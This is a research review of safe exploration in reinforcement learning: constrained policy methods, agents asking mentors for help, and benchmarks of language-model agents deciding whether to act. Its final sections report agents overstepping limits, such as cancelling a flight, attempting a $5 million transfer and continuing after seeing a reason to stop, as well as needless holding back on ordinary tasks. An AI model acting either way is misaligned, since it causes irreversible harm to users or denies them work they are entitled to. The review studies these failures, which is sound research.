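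The barrier also pushes the policy away from the limit, with a force proportional to η/mᵢ. If η is 0.1, this factor is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the push becomes 50 times as strong. This helps only if the policy doesn't jump over the barrier in a single update, so each update is cautious:

1. The algorithm samples responses from the current policy and asks evaluators whether each one meets each constraint. It estimates the margins from their answers and subtracts an allowance for error, which makes the push stronger than it strictly needs to be.
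2. It changes the policy very slightly in many random directions, and evaluators compare the new responses with the old ones. The share of votes for each side gives an estimate of how the change affects helpfulness and harmlessness. Each pair uses the same random seed, so the responses differ only where the two policies do.
3. It moves the policy in the direction that improves the barrier objective, with a step so small that no margin can lose more than half its value.

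A margin of 0.4 is therefore at least 0.2 after one update. The growing push keeps repeated halving from bringing the margin arbitrarily close to zero. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no margin falls below a fixed positive floor, and that the trial policies in step 2 keep margins of at least half that floor. The floor shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. For three constraints, it is about a hundred-thousandth of η even in the best case their formula allows.

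The proof assumes that training starts from a policy already known to satisfy every constraint with some room to spare. Chen and colleagues suggest a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good examples. That is reasonable for a chatbot, whose developers can test it before training begins. It is a much bigger assumption for an agent in an unfamiliar setting, where finding a safe policy may be most of the problem. (A mentor who takes over when the agent is unsure can fill the same gap.)

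The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method, which adjusts its penalties as training goes on, much like the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. The first test was a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. Between 67% and 69% of the primal-dual method's policies broke a constraint, depending on how noisy the judgments were. None of ZO-LBPG's did, and its smallest margin was about 0.05. The second test used a language model with three billion parameters, though training adjusted only eight numbers in a small add-on:

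| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies over the limit during training | None | 43.5% |
| Worst margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 for ZO-LBPG at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

ZO-LBPG had no violations but was somewhat less helpful, which seems a good trade where a violation is serious. However, a program simulated all the human judgments in both tests. The language model test used 256 simulated evaluators for every question. With one safety constraint, that test's settings imply about 157 million answers over 300 updates.

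The theory is no cheaper. To get within roughly ε of the best possible policy, ZO-LBPG needs a number of human answers that grows as

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is now the number of adjustable parameters. For ε = 0.1 and the eight parameters of the experiment, the first term is 100 million and the second about 330 billion. Chen and colleagues stress that the first term does not depend on d, but with eight parameters it becomes the larger one only when ε is below about 0.00003. Practical runs may need far fewer answers than the bound, but no team of human evaluators could supply even the 157 million of the experiment.

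ZO-LBPG's constraints, like CPO's, apply to expected values. Suppose that responses score between 0 and 1 for harmlessness and the required average is 0.95. A policy whose responses score 1 in 96% of cases and 0 in the other 4% averages 0.96, so it satisfies the constraint. The guarantee covers every policy in training, but those policies can still produce harmful responses.

Another approach checks the policy after training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. They train the policy under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then test it on prompts they had set aside. If the upper confidence bound on its average harm is within the limit, the algorithm, HC-RLHF, returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and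 the developers can keep their old model. The user chooses how often the algorithm may approve an unsafe policy, for instance in at most 5% of runs.

HC-RLHF's safety test comes after training, which is acceptable for a chatbot if nobody acts on its training responses. But the test cannot prevent damage by an agent that learns in a real kitchen. It also measures harm with a learned model, so its guarantee is only as good as that model's predictions.

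### Is a constraint just another objective?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic doubt in the discussion of the post "Exploring safe exploration". He counts the constraints in such methods as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained optimisation is mostly a way to specify what the agent should do, and it helps with safe exploration only to the extent that it limits what the agent tries during training. Ray and colleagues had already described a similar criticism, that constraints merely move the alignment problem (the problem of getting agents to do what their users intend) elsewhere. For example, an agent making soup could add poison whether its designer forgot to forbid it or forgot to penalise it.

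The mathematics partly supports Hubinger. A Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty, and with the right penalty the best policy is usually the same as under the constraint. But an agent learning that policy can behave very differently under a penalty than under a constraint. In the Pong experiment, both agents received a penalty for the same human-defined catastrophe, yet only the one without a Blocker kept causing it. Blocking therefore prevented catastrophes during exploration that the penalty alone did not, though the designer still has to specify what is forbidden, as with a penalty.

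Ray and colleagues argue that constraints might make that job easier. People can teach an agent a cost function with the same kinds of feedback they use for rewards. A rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture. It is encouraging that the Pong Blocker transferred to new agents, but it did so only within the same game.

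Some harms don't suit a hard limit. Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, gave the example of a robot arm. Crashing into the table is an accident, but some movements just wear the arm out faster, and the designer would like fewer of them without banning them. An ordinary penalty seems better for those movements.

In the same discussion, the researcher Rohin Shah defended methods like that of Saunders and colleagues as ways to use what engineers already know, for example to train a self-driving car without a single collision. He was less convinced that this notion of an accident makes sense for very powerful AI systems. His defence holds where engineers have the relevant knowledge, as in Pong, where the overseers knew what to forbid and could label an action when the agent proposed it, before it did any harm. A cost model that learns only from what has already happened would, like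 a reward model, learn about a danger only after the harm, unless its makers train it on imagined scenes, as ReQueST does for rewards. If nobody foresaw the danger, as ROME's developers may not have foreseen cryptocurrency mining, a person watching might still recognise it in time, but a rule written beforehand would not cover it.

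## Can an agent stay safe by asking for help?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions that nobody has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing shows beforehand which is which. If the agent tries one to find out, it may never get to use what it learned. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A better learning algorithm doesn't solve it, because any rule for choosing will do badly either in this world or in one where the two actions are swapped, if not in both.

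Theorists escape the problem by making one of three assumptions:

- **All errors are recoverable.** The agent restarts from time to time, or can get from any state back to any other. Some researchers build this into the scoring instead, by comparing the agent with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, because all actions there are equally bad.
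- **The agent has prior knowledge.** It may know which actions are forbidden, or start from a safe policy, as ZO-LBPG does.
- **The agent can get help.** A mentor shows it what to do when it asks.

Unacceptable outcomes rule out the first assumption, and the second requires someone to identify the danger in advance. A mentor, by contrast, only has to act well in the current situation. Unlike the overseer in the Pong experiment, who watched every frame, a mentor waits to be asked, so the agent has to ask at the right moments.

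### Survival as a product

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when an agent can stay safe by asking a mentor for help. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

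Most learning theory adds up payoffs and requires only that the average error shrink to zero, which is too weak here. An agent with a 1% risk at every step has an average payoff of 0.99, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about e^−100. Survival can become less likely even as the average improves. If the average risk over T steps is 1/√T, it falls from 1% for 10,000 steps to 0.1% for a million. But the risks add up to √T, so the chance of survival falls from about e^−100 to about e^−1,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to both approach zero as runs get longer. Total regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

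Asking only saves effort if the answers carry over to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization":

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. In words, if the agent is in x and copies what the mentor did in x′, its risk differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

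Even so, asking for help does not keep an agent safe in general. For any algorithm that asks on a vanishing share of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe when the mentor would certainly have survived. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they cut the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

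The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The algorithm has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner.
- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that the policies can sort between two actions in every possible way. The situations must then also be somewhat random, so that an opponent cannot pick them exactly.

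Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep picking distances ever closer to the cut-off. Under either condition, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

### When the algorithm asks

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

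1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At each step it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up that policy's action.
2. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
3. If the situation is similar enough, it takes the action without asking.
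4. Now and then it also asks at random, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. The check depends on the action as well as the situation. If the mentor has never put drain cleaner in anything, a cooking agent has no similar case to go by, so it asks before adding any, however many ordinary soups it has made.

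The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so matching the mentor provides little safety if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent.

### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. Their proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

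1. They start with an algorithm that learns the mentor's answer after every step. Asking only at random steps, and learning only from those, turns it into an algorithm that needs occasional answers.
2. Adding the similarity check turns that into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every problem of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change. If its regret for catastrophe over T steps is at most R, its regret for reward is at most (T + 1)R.

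The third reduction concerns how far an agent's reward falls behind its mentor's, which can happen because the agent chooses worse actions or ends up in worse states. The algorithm receives no payoff information, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions that measure how far the agent's path has drifted from the mentor's. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average loss of reward per step goes to zero.

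The main theorem says that, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy class, an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while asking less and less often. It needs no resets, and there can be infinitely many states, as long as similar states also lead to similar results. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. As a share of all steps, this is T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps and one dimension, the share is about 3%. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and getting it down to 1% would take 10^44 steps.

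Plaut and colleagues note that an older bound, for environments where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent, so the slow rate seems to come from having to cover so many dimensions rather than from the danger. They expect recorded data could replace many of the questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances between situations perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

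### Earlier Bayesian answers

In two earlier methods, the agent decides when to ask for help by tracking which worlds are still plausible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks that the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If any hypothesis fails this check, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

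This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. The advisor must also have some chance of taking the best action in every state, but a small chance is enough, so the agent can end up much better than its advisor. In a run 16 times as long, the agent needs to ask only about twice as many questions, and its total regret grows about eightfold. The result requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

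*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many possible worlds. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It tends to ask the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, and it always asks when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

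The proof that this prevents disasters nobody has thought of is simple. Take any event E that has never happened, such as drain cleaner in the soup. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once E happens. No observation can count against that model until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps taking the model into account and avoids causing E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

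1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in that model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

The argument applies to pleasant surprises as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent may not try useful things until the mentor does them. The argument also assumes that the agent's models include the true environment. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and stops asking for help, but they did not prove how long this takes. They also have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

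### Do reward models know when they are unsure?

Leike and colleagues had proposed a more practical trigger, where the agent defers to a human or chooses cautiously when its reward model is very uncertain. But they warned that the deep learning methods of 2018 did not estimate uncertainty well enough to handle unfamiliar states reliably. ReQueST uses the same kind of uncertainty signal to choose its queries.

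*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, reports that most approaches still predict a single number and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. It found that the model's size and starting point affected the results most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from other design choices.

Confidence estimates can be very good on familiar data. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% for a reward model that picks the better of two answers. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. However, the researchers adjusted the confidence scores on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the test cases closely resembled those used for the adjustment. An average can also hide the rare, confident errors that matter here. Being 99% confident but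 wrong in one case out of 1,000 adds only about 0.1 percentage points to a model's calibration error.

Confidence estimates have a mixed record on unfamiliar data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which judge the steps of a solution to a maths problem. Without correction, they consistently overestimated the chance of success, so an agent that asks for help only when it expects trouble could ask too rarely. The paper's correction largely removed this bias, but the other methods it tested did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studied language models that answer questions. Rewarding only correct answers made their confidence less reliable on unfamiliar datasets, while adding a reward for good calibration made it more reliable. Training can therefore improve these estimates, but the tests concern wrong answers, and a reward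 model's confidence about a disaster could be much less reliable.

### Do language-model agents ask before they act?

Agents built on language models usually decide for themselves whether to ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, messages, purchases and similar tasks. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks for a tidy Downloads folder, and the agent can either move a file to the Trash or delete it permanently. When the models only judged a proposed action, they did respond to this kind of difference: making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. (Some of the pairs also changed something else, so part of the effect may have another cause.)

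The models asked much less often when they had to do the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it asked the user something in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. All ten models showed a drop. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission. Even so, cautious answers in a questionnaire are not a good reason to trust an agent.

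*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out and the other contains a reason to stop or ask. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The models held back about as often on tasks that changed something (63%) as on tasks that only involved looking things up (62%), so they did not seem to treat changes as a reason for extra care.

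Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In tasks where the reason to stop came up partway through, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would not be enough in those cases, because the agent continued despite the warning.

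In other cases, the agent gets no warning. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) looked at what stops an agent before it makes an irreversible change to a record. When a search tool returned only the first matching customer and did not indicate that there were others, the newest models in the tests acted as if there were only one. The paper recommends that such tools either list all the matches or themselves check a detail such as the customer's street. Listing all the matches reduces privacy because the agent sees other customers' data.

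### Too many questions, and mentors who miss the danger

An agent could avoid most of these failures by asking about everything, but then it would hardly save anyone any work. The models in DelegationBench already held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most human annotators would have acted. They also acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most annotators would not have. Asking more often would reduce these unwanted actions but make the models hold back unnecessarily more often. The benchmark's reference answers came from three students who often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

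Clear rules help a lot with deciding when to ask. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time. But someone has to foresee the danger and write the rule.

Needless questions also make the useful ones harder to spot. Say the email assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a ruinous action at each step, and it asks about 90% of ruinous actions and 5% of harmless ones. The user then gets about 550 harmless questions for every dangerous one, and may well start approving them without reading. If the user still catches 90% of the ruinous actions the assistant asks about, 19% of all ruinous actions go ahead. The chance of a catastrophe in 10,000 steps falls from 63% to 17%, but over 100,000 steps it is 85%.

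A careful user can also miss the danger. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions alone. This favours asking the mentor what to do over asking for approval. In the theoretical work, the mentor chooses the action, so the agent can benefit from the mentor's good habits even if the mentor can't explain them. Language-model agents often propose an action and ask for approval instead. In DelegationBench, agents took the action in 117 of 120 cases after a plain yes to a simple request for permission. Someone who would never think of changing a computer's main version of Python might still approve the change when an agent suggests it. Asking the user how to proceed would avoid that but leave the user with more of the work.
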